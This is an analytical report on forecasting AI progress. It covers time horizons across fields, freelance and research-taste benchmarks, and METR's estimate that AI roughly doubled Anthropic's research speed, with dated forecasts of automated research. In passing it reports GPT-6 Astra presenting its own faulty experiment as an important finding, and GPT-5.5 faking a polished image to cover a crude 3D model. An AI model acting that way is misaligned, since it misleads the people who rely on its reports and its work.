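Most of METR's own tasks come from software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates time horizons on nine benchmarks, several of them from other fields. It uses published scores and estimates of how long the tasks take people to calculate the length of task that the best AIs of early 2025 would complete half the time.

| Field | 50% horizon, early 2025 | Doubling time |
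| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's software and AI research tasks | About 100 minutes | About 4 months |
| Competitive programming, contest mathematics, science questions | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Using websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla's Full Self-Driving) | Not comparable | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

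AI's horizon in software was similar to its horizons on mathematics and science questions. It was about 50 times as long as the horizon for computer use, where an AI has to click and type in ordinary programs, but computer use was improving about as fast. At four months per doubling, a 50-fold increase takes 5.6 doublings, or a little under two years. If both trends continued, computer use would reach software's early-2025 horizon in early 2027 and remain about two years behind.

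At METR's rates, time horizons grew eightfold a year in software but only 1.5-fold in driving, so software's lead over driving grew about fivefold a year.

These figures are rough. For a practice version of the AIME, an American mathematics contest, METR guessed how a strong contestant would divide three hours among 15 questions. For another mathematics benchmark, one researcher timed himself. For benchmarks that publish only an overall score, METR had to assume that success falls with task length as quickly as it does on METR's own tasks. On one coding benchmark where METR could test this assumption, it made growth look faster than it was.

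A time horizon is also a poor measure of a model's ability when longer tasks aren't much harder. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from those scores gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video.

The choice of fields may matter even more. People mostly build benchmarks from tasks that are cheap to run and score, and perhaps in fields where they expect progress soon. METR pointed out that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that the nine benchmarks barely test the main skills of either. The comparison is good evidence that AI was about equally strong at several kinds of reasoning with checkable answers, but it can't show how AI's ability at software compares with its ability at most other jobs.

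AI has since become much better at using computers. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, and took about 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. METR used the original OSWorld, so these scores don't show whether the two-year lag has shrunk.

### Research tasks that need judgement

In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported that AIs usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation tasks. The team also tested AIs on tasks that a program can't mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, AIs designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, AIs scored philosophical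 arguments and did worse than people.

AIs were improving at evaluation design, though. METR rated the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Apparently an AI's design can barely clear METR's bar without anyone at METR wanting to use it. How much this counts against AI depends on how often METR would want to use people's designs, since most ideas for new evaluations presumably go nowhere. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

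Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, found much stronger research judgement. They set eight open-ended problems in AI research, on subjects such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. An AI or a human expert proposed experiments in words, and a separate coding AI, the same one for everybody, carried them out. Each attempt could use 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip. At least two experts tried each problem, 24 in all, and Jaffe and Sherburn took the best expert attempt on each problem as the standard. They measured experimental taste by how much computing it saved:

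compute multiplier = expert's computing time ÷ AI's computing time to reach the same score

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost $282 per attempt, against $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

In the same experiments, the quality of the AIs' final results relative to the experts' doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. AIs have quickly become more efficient at reaching an expert's result, but have improved on that result much more slowly.

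METR's findings are compatible with these because the two groups tested different parts of a researcher's job. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves and supplied a reliable score that usually took under ten minutes to calculate. An AI designing an evaluation for METR has to decide what is worth measuring. Jaffe and Sherburn say they didn't test AI on choosing problems.

To test what happens when the goal is less clear, they hid the scoring method from two AIs on four of the problems. The AIs' multipliers fell to 49% and 40% of their usual values, but with only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant. If the multiplier doubles every three months, halving it sets progress back by only about three months, which would suggest that AI will soon cope with messier research.

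But the AIs still had a defined problem to work on. Both built their own test sets in almost every run, and Opus 5.0 often used public data that matched what it predicted the hidden test would be like. An AI can evidently make an evaluation good enough to guide its own work, but METR's staff presumably wanted one that would tell them something new.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for originality. An AI labelled 540 of the AIs' final submissions and found no component that wasn't already in the literature. The experts' submissions had none either. About a fifth of the experts' submissions followed an existing recipe, 72% combined known methods and 8% modified a known method. The experts were better at telling a real improvement from luck. The best of them first measured how much results varied between identical runs, which Claude Fable 5.1 rarely did.

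Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests something closer to the choice of problems. Experienced AI safety researchers compared research proposals in pairs, and AIs had to predict which one the researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with the benchmark's answers about 77% of the time, so disagreement among people limits how well any AI could score. The best AI, Fable 5, scored 60%, while guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, the standard error on that score is about five percentage points, so the AI's judgement was at best slightly better than chance.

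### Paid work in other occupations

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI can complete a freelance project to a standard a paying client would accept. It contains 240 real projects in 23 fields, from architecture and animation to data analysis and web apps, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report on the index by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The professionals who first did the projects took a median of 11.5 hours. Human judges compare each AI's work with the professional's.

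The best AI completed 2.5% of the projects to that standard when the index appeared in October 2025. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Fable 5 at 15.8%, Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Part of the rise comes from a better set-up. For example, a second AI criticised the newer models' drafts, and the testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project to cover its higher prices.

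The Center for AI Safety found that projects which took people longer were no harder for AI. Current models could finish some coding and digital art projects in minutes, but couldn't transcribe music or try out a real-time game, both of which a professional can do quickly. Forecasters therefore can't assume from a time horizon in software that AI will soon do remote jobs of the same length.

OpenAI's GDPval also compares AI's work with that of professionals, in 44 occupations from the sectors that contribute most to the US economy. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional in 70.9% of comparisons. The same model completed 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. GDPval's tasks mostly call for documents, spreadsheets and presentations that the AI can produce from supplied files, while many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects require 3D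 models, video or sound. How close AI appears to professional level therefore depends heavily on which paid work the testers choose.

More recent benchmarks are harder. The College Fix reports on Agents' Last Exam, a set of more than 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations that Berkeley researchers assembled with experts. Frontier AIs scored below 25% overall, and all of them, including Fable 5, scored zero on the hardest tier. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports AI scores on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including software engineering, law, finance and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3%, followed by Fable 5.2 with 16.4%.

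A lower score on one of these tests doesn't show that AI is worse in that field, because test writers decide how hard the tasks are. Grading differs too. By default, Kan and colleagues give no partial credit in law and finance, so an AI that gets most of a legal task right can still score zero. To compare fields fairly, researchers need to know how a professional would score on each set of tasks under the same grading rules.

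Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as drafting short articles and designing graphics, and held them to the standard it expects of its employees (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected or revised all of the work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November 2026, Hong tested newer models and again found that none met the employee standard.

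In the October test, AIs generally did better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even after it was given many examples of Epoch's graphic style, while a human designer made a clean one. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment that gave the tested models too little room to answer, so 22% of runs returned nothing. GPT-6 Astra then reported this as an important finding about the models instead of a mistake in its set-up.

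This test is some of the best evidence that AI is ahead in software when the same employer sets the standards. But the coding tasks were also clearer, so the test doesn't show whether AI did better on them because they were software or because they were clearer. Hong and colleagues also left out a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

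### Passing the tests isn't always enough

Coding scores may exaggerate how much of an engineer's work AI can do. METR's *Notes* summarises a March 2026 study of code changes by AI agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in public software projects. The projects' maintainers would have refused to merge about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. At that rate, an AI that passed the tests on 80% of the problems would have produced an acceptable change on only about 40%.

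METR cautions that better prompting or human feedback could have made the AIs more useful. A human engineer can also revise a change after a reviewer rejects it. The study covers AI agents from before March 2026, so the share of rejected changes may well be lower now.

The Center for AI Safety found a similar problem outside software. It built an AI judge to mark freelance projects and adjusted it to agree with human judges on older models. On newer models the AI judge was much too generous, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people accepted 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people accepted 8.3%. This is partly because judging requires opening the files in specialist programs and inspecting them properly, which AI is still bad at. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a good-looking picture of a bathroom, while its 3D model was crude.

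Automatic marking overstated AI's success by a factor of about two in code and two to three in freelance projects, though it still put the models in roughly the right order in the latter. A field that researchers measure mainly by automatic tests, as they do software, will therefore look further ahead than a field where customers judge the work.

### Mathematics

AI's results in mathematics are the most obvious challenge to the idea that coding comes first. Todd reports that AI's best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems with known answers, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. That month an OpenAI model seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

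More results followed in November. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) describes a research system that used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing by the third day. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model wrote a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Mathematicians had known for three decades that the theorem was true, but the model had to write out the argument in enough detail for a program to check every step.

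AI did all this while still falling short of Epoch's standard for ordinary employees. The contrast is sharpest for GPT-6 Astra. The model that misread its own faulty experiment also set a record on Epoch's index of mathematics benchmarks, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

Mathematics is a counterexample to "coding first" if the phrase means that AI will reach the top of software engineering before the top of any other field. AI now solves problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve, while companies still employ software engineers. METR's 2025 comparison had already suggested this, since AI time horizons were doubling about every three months in contest mathematics, slightly faster than in METR's software tasks.

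Most forecasters need only the weaker claim that software engineering will come before most other skilled work. That claim can hold even if mathematics comes first, because few people are mathematicians. But early success in mathematics supports a different explanation for why software comes early, which is that AI masters checkable work first. If so, mathematics and coding should both come early, in either order.

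The famous results also make mathematics as a profession look more automated than it is. If an AI attempted 3,000 open problems and solved 300, that would be an astonishing achievement, even with a 90% failure rate. A company couldn't replace an engineer with an AI that failed at 90% of its assignments, because someone else decides which assignments matter and the product needs nearly all of them. Besides proving theorems, mathematicians also choose questions, build theories and supervise students. It is therefore fairer to compare a proof with a well-specified program, which AI is also very good at writing, and the two fields then look much more alike.

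### Do abilities in different fields rise together?

If one general ability drove AI's progress everywhere, then forecasters could use coding scores to predict progress in other work, even if coding were ahead. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, gives some support to this idea. Lee reports these scores for two leading models at the release of GPT-6 Astra:

| Model | Overall | Software engineering |
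| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead overall and three points behind in software. Jaffe and Sherburn's results give a rough way to convert these points into time. The multiplier they measured has recently doubled every three months, or every 4.6 points on the index, which implies that leading models gain about 1.5 points a month. Three points is therefore about two months of progress. Companies do specialise, but the differences are small compared with how fast the whole group of models is improving.

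The index compares AI models with one another, not with people, so GPT-6 Astra's score of 170 in mathematics doesn't mean that it was closer to human experts in mathematics than in software.

Kan and colleagues found a larger mismatch on their harder tasks. They call GPT-6.2 Astra bad at software engineering, although it ranked first overall across their 11 fields. Safety filters complicate the ranking, because some models refuse tasks in biology, cybersecurity and alignment. Still, if performance depended on a single general ability, the overall leader shouldn't be weak in one of the fields models are trained on most heavily.

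Even a very high correlation between AI scores in different fields would be weak evidence of a shared ability. Almost every AI skill has improved since 2023, so scores in any two fields will correlate strongly across models from different years, even if the skills are separate. Forecasters would learn more by comparing models from the same month. If the best model at coding were usually also the best at legal work, that would suggest a shared ability. If extra training on code left a model's legal scores unchanged, that would suggest separate abilities.

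Benchmarks can also show only that the skills they measure improve together. Understanding AI, a newsletter, points out that most AI benchmarks use well-defined, self-contained and easily verified tasks, unlike much of what people do at work. A correlation between coding and mathematics scores is weak evidence of whether AI is also getting better at managing a department.

### Physical work

Physical work is the most likely to come last. Moravec's paradox gives a reason to expect this, and METR's figures for driving fit it, with a doubling time about five times as long as for software. But driving is only one physical job, and it is unusual in how much reliability it requires. METR based its estimate on how long Tesla's system drives between failures. An AI that succeeded at a difficult programming task half the time would be useful, because someone can review its code before using it, but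 a car that failed that often on a motorway would kill people.

Even if AI could do every desk job, it wouldn't replace most nurses while robots remained clumsy, because nurses need to talk to patients, notice what is wrong and use their hands, often at the same time.

### Telling the two kinds of lead apart

Researchers could test whether AI is really further ahead in software by sampling tasks from software, accounting, law and other professions in proportion to how often people do them, including tasks with vague instructions. Employers or customers in each field would then decide whether to accept each piece of work, without knowing whether AI or a person did it. AI would have a real lead in software if its acceptance rate came closer to the human rate there than in the other professions, even on equally vague tasks.

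Existing results allow only a crude version of this comparison:

| | A program can check the result | People have to judge the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software and AI research | Horizons of up to 27 hours; experimental taste 2.3 times the experts' | About half of test-passing code changes unacceptable; no useful evaluation designs |
| Other fields | 94% on FrontierMath; hundreds of important open problems solved | 15.8% of freelance projects acceptable; worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments |

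The cells use different units, so only large differences between them are meaningful. In both rows, AI is strong in the left column and much weaker in the right, which suggests that the kind of checking matters more than the field. Greenblatt's 40- to 60-fold difference between easily checked software tasks and typical ones at AI companies also supports this, and it is about as large as the difference METR found between software and computer use.

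A program can mark most tasks in the computer-use benchmarks, yet AI was far behind on them in 2025. The OSWorld paper attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. AI also had far fewer recordings of people using computers to learn from than examples of code. Some of AI's lead in software over other office work may therefore come from plentiful data and from the work being done in text.

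Changes over time could help separate these explanations. If checkability is what matters, AI should improve quickly at almost any skill once companies have a good way to score it. In a small example from games, Mantell and Stewart report that the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty within six months. A similar jump in bookkeeping or contract drafting, soon after companies learned to grade that work, would be much stronger evidence that checkability matters. If AI instead kept improving faster at software than at other work that companies could grade just as well, software would have some advantage besides checkability.

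## How long after automated coding would broad competence arrive?

Forecasters who expect a short gap think that automated coding will speed up AI research, and that faster research will soon make AI better at everything else. To test an idea for a better training method, a researcher writes the code for an experiment, runs it on the company's chips and interprets the result. If AI does the programming in an hour instead of two days, the company can test more ideas and find improvements sooner. It then uses those improvements to train better models, which help more with the next round of research.

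People who study AI companies disagree about how strong this loop is. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes some who think fully automated research is coming and could rapidly accelerate AI progress. Others see AI's role in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

### From automated coding to better research

The AI Futures Model simulates AI's coding ability and research taste, and how both affect the speed of research. Its main inputs are growth in computing power and human labour, METR's time-horizon trend, and estimates of how much each kind of progress helps the others. Only some of these values come from data, so the AI Futures Project runs the model many times with different guesses for the rest. The simulation has three stages:

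| Stage | Start and end | What mainly decides its length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | Today to AC | Growth in compute and labour, and the time horizon that AC requires |
| Research taste | AC to SAR | How much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's taste already is at AC, and how fast it improves |
| Accelerating progress | SAR to TED-AI and beyond | Whether AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find |

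The gap therefore consists of the whole research-taste stage and part of the accelerating stage.

Faster coding might not shorten the gap much by itself. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, uses a standard economic formula for how faster coding raises a researcher's total output:

U = [β g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

U is the factor by which output rises, β is the share of their time that researchers used to spend on coding, and g is the speed-up in coding. σ measures how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking and discussion. Kwa takes β to be about a half and argues that σ is at least 0.5. If σ is 0.5, even infinitely fast coding would only quadruple a researcher's output. If σ is 1, output has no ceiling, and coding 100 times as fast would raise it tenfold.

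An AI with better research taste chooses better experiments, so it learns more from the same number of chips. The AI Futures Project expects improvements in taste to be the main cause of any very fast acceleration. The parameter that most affects the length of the gap is how much AI's taste improves for a given amount of general AI progress.

Suppose it takes 12 months to double AI's capability, and each further doubling needs 50% more research effort than the one before. If each doubling improves AI's taste enough to make research twice as productive, the next doubling takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months, and the one after that takes less than seven. If better taste adds only 25% to productivity, the next two doublings take more than 14 and 17 months, and progress slows unless the company gets more chips.

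In some of the project's simulations, AI goes from SAR to artificial superintelligence (ASI) within months. ASI is a higher milestone than TED-AI. It requires that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, AI's lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over a typical professional. In other simulations, the acceleration fades, and AI reaches ASI only after the supply of compute has grown.

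In December 2025 the model, with Lifland's inputs, gave a 26% chance that ASI would follow AC within a year and a 43% chance that it would follow within three. Lifland's own estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips, and because companies could switch to research that needs less compute. Since TED-AI comes before ASI, his estimates imply at least a 60% chance that TED-AI would follow AC within three years. Kokotajlo trusted the model less on what happens after AC than on when AC arrives.

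AI might also take over most research without first mastering all of coding. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a model with eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. At the rates of progress in early 2026, its median forecast was that AI would do more than 99% of AI research and development by late 2032. Most of its simulations reached 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035, which required neither full coding automation nor superhuman research taste.

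### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI is already speeding up research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From mid-August to late October, a small team examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its employees. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applied only to well-specified tasks, and the team would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

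Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the results of several ways of analysing it:

| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
| --- | --- |
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
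| Alternative assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which could make comparisons with other companies' models misleading.

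METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed with each other about the causes. According to Brinsa, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

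Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. The published benchmark analysis alone is compatible with both almost no acceleration and nearly a tripling, so METR's conclusion of "about twice" depends heavily on its judgement of data outsiders haven't seen.

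METR was mostly measuring how much faster people do research with AI's help. It said AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Anthropic's researchers told METR they had seen signs that this could change soon.

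Anthropic itself was unsure whether AI had doubled the speed of its research. In August it said publicly that the speedup had not yet reached a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

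### How much faster researchers must be working

If AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) works out how much faster in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

The calculation starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the company's algorithms. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Suppose better algorithms used to provide a share *a* of the growth in effective compute, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate. To double the overall rate, algorithms must improve *s* times as fast, where:

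a × s + (1 − a) = 2, so s = 1 + 1/a

Algorithms must now improve 2.5 times as fast if they used to provide two thirds of the growth, or three times as fast if they provided half. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it.

Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are equally important:

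research speed = √(labour × experiment compute)

If only labour speeds up, research speed grows with the square root of labour speed. Labour would therefore have to be four to nine times as fast for algorithms to improve two to three times as fast.

This would be enough to start the acceleration but not sustain it, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's human workforce is still growing at roughly the old rate, so AI has to supply more and more labour to keep up the pace. Cotra suggests the current speed-up in labour may be about tenfold, but could be substantially higher or lower.

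A tenfold speed-up in this sense is worth much more than ten times as many employees. It is as if every researcher could do ten days of thinking, reading, talking and programming in one day. Ten times as many people would get in each other's way, and many would have to wait for someone else's results.

The answer depends a lot on the assumption that labour and compute are equally important. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published before METR's assessment, Greenblatt put slightly more weight on labour:

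research speed = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Greenblatt also considered labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. If algorithms used to provide two thirds of progress, doubling overall progress would require these speed-ups in labour, before allowing for ideas that get harder to find:

| Exponent on labour | Labour speed-up needed to double overall progress |
| --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 21 times |
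| 0.5 (Cotra) | 6.3 times |
| 0.55 (Greenblatt) | 5.3 times |
| 0.7 | 3.7 times |

Greenblatt understood that the AI Futures Model would require a speed-up of about eight times.

Other evidence about labour at Anthropic includes both higher and lower estimates. In informal Slack polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence, employees estimated that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. In an earlier review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and noted that it is hard to get accurate answers to such questions.

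The amount of code employees produce gives a lower estimate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's employees each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa calculates that if researchers used to spend half their time coding, eight times the code would multiply a researcher's output by about √8 = 2.8. But AI-written code may be longer than necessary, and people now build things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as an elaborate chart of a project's tasks. Kwa's central estimate was 2.5.

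Greenblatt's formula converts these estimates into rates of overall progress. A 2.5-fold speed-up in labour would make overall progress about 1.4 times as fast, and a 12-fold speed-up about 2.9 times as fast. METR's estimate of twice the old rate is between them. Kwa's figure is probably too low for October, because it is from earlier in the year and counts only AI's help with code. The poll figure is probably too high, unless ideas have become so much harder to find that this has already cancelled out a lot of the benefit.

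### Dating the Superhuman AI Researcher

A few days after METR published its assessment, Lifland and colleagues used it to forecast SAR, the point at which a company could do without human researchers. They estimated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, and dated SAR in six ways:

| Method | Date of SAR |
| --- | --- |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
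| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolate how much extra research speed each point on the Epoch index brings | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolate Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Extrapolate employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

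The method with the earliest date is also meant to account for more than most of the others. It includes the further acceleration from automating more research, whereas the straight-line extrapolation of taste assumes that progress stays at its recent pace. Lifland and colleagues also tried keeping only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.2 times in May 2026 as well as 1.7 times in November. This gave a later date, because the speedup grows more slowly in those runs than in most runs that reach 1.7 by November.

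Davidson's model estimates that superintelligence would take about a year, but this estimate holds only if better software can keep accelerating progress without more chips.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's approach to measuring how much research AI does, the quantity being extrapolated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a similar extrapolation by Todd, in which Claude would be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. A straight line through such figures could easily be too optimistic if the last few per cent of research tasks are much harder than the rest.

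The spread from February 2027 to mid-2028 understates the uncertainty, because nearly all of these methods rely on recent data from one company. If Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was a temporary burst, most of the dates are too early. The forecasters also warn that employees' reports may be too optimistic, although the estimate based on those reports is the latest of the dates.

Less than three months earlier, their own model had made this acceleration look very unlikely. Even its most aggressive version, with Kokotajlo's inputs, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7 times in November 2026. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speed-up this year, of 1.15 to 1.3 times.

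Lifland and colleagues considered wrong parameter values and missing mechanisms, but reached no firm conclusion about why the model had failed. One of their main candidate explanations is that an AI close to AC, which still needs a few engineers, might speed up research almost as much as one that needs none. If so, a company would get much of the benefit of automated coding before reaching AC.

The filtered runs suggest another explanation. In the median filtered run, AI's research taste already matched a median researcher's in September 2026, which is better than in most of the original runs. Jaffe and Sherburn's results make taste that good believable for choosing experiments on a well-defined problem, but not for choosing which problems to work on.

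Filtering is also risky if under 4% of simulations reach a speed-up of 1.7, because the new forecast then depends on unusual combinations of inputs, which may be the wrong explanation for what happened. The forecasters could also be fitting their model to an overestimate. At the low end of METR's range, overall progress is 1.3 times as fast. If AI caused 80% of the increase, its contribution is about 1.24 times, which is within the range Greenblatt had expected.

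### Scarce compute for experiments

The supply of chips would still limit how fast automated researchers could work. Under Greenblatt's formula, if the supply of experiment compute stays the same, ten times as much labour makes research 3.5 times as fast, and 100 times as much makes it only 12.6 times as fast. If labour and compute are harder to substitute for each other than the formula assumes, there may be a ceiling on how much extra labour can speed up research. Erdil's doubts about how far AI can improve itself rest on this limit.

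Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that much of the speedup has come from more compute for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train the company's models as the explanation, but not faster growth in the compute that researchers use to test ideas. A company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas worth testing has a strong incentive to give them more chips.

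Suppose AI makes labour K times as fast and the company responds by giving researchers K times as much experiment compute. With exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, research also becomes K times as fast, and labour accounts for 55% of the speedup. Tadepalli applies that split to METR's 80%, attributing 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute.

This would also change Cotra's result. If algorithms are improving 2.5 times as fast and experiment compute has grown along with labour, then labour needs to be only 2.5 times as fast, instead of more than six times. The measured progress would be the same, but AI would be much further from replacing researchers.

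Tadepalli's calculation assumes that each extra unit of compute costs the same however much Anthropic uses. In practice, Anthropic has to buy scarce chips or take them from training and paying customers. If each additional chip costs more than the last, the company will add fewer of them, and AI's share of the credit will be larger. Tadepalli estimates that the marginal cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute for that share to reach 80%. METR may also have meant to credit AI with the effect of extra compute, on the grounds that researchers could only use it because AI was writing their code.

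People who expect a short gap have several replies to the compute objection. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how much that finding depends on the company buying more chips or moving them from other uses. A company that uses a quarter of its compute for experiments can at most quadruple that amount by moving chips before it needs a bigger supply.

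Kwa estimates that the supply of compute is also growing about threefold a year. Under Greenblatt's formula, this would make research about 1.6 times as fast each year, even without more labour. AI with good research taste also wastes fewer experiments. On one problem, the best AI in Jaffe and Sherburn's study matched an expert's result with less than half the compute, which is equivalent to more than doubling the supply of chips for that problem. This advantage may not carry over to experiments on the largest models, which a company can run only a few times.

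The compute objection is therefore stronger against a gap of a few months than against one of a few years. Over a few months, a company is mostly limited to the chips it already has, but at Kwa's rate its supply would grow 27-fold in three years.

### Ideas that get harder to find

A burst of progress may also slow as researchers use up the best ideas. Suppose research effort has to double every year to keep algorithms improving at their old rate. If algorithms improve twice as fast, the company uses two years' worth of ideas each year, so effort has to quadruple annually. Ordinary growth in staff and compute supplies one doubling, and AI has to supply the other.

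Under Cotra's formula, research effort grows with the square root of labour, so the speed-up AI gives to labour has to quadruple each year to supply that extra doubling of effort. A fourfold speed-up at the start would have to reach eightfold after six months and 16-fold after a year just to keep progress at twice the old rate.

People usually reply that better AI will supply the extra labour and improve at choosing what to work on. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. This gives some support to the view that the gap will be short, but it covers only about a year of faster progress, and the returns could fall later.

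Jaffe and Sherburn's study gives a reason for caution, since it found that AI was improving much faster at matching experts cheaply than at surpassing them. It may become much cheaper to use AI to find the improvements that experts would have found, while AI may progress more slowly on the harder ideas that a long acceleration would need.

### Data from the world

AI research happens almost entirely on computers, but much of what lawyers, doctors and managers know comes from dealing with people and seeing what happens. To train an AI to run a hospital department, a company would want records of how managers made decisions, what they knew at the time and how things turned out. Some of those records don't exist, hospitals may refuse to share others, and the effects of a reorganisation might take a year to appear, however fast AI researchers work.

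The AI Futures Model largely leaves this problem out, in effect assuming that the supply of useful data improves in proportion to algorithms. Lifland guessed in December 2025 that modelling data properly would lengthen the forecasts a bit, at least where AI-generated data is a poor substitute. Kokotajlo thinks people have exaggerated most supposed limits of current AI, but he made partial exceptions for its difficulty in continuing to learn on the job and in learning from few examples.

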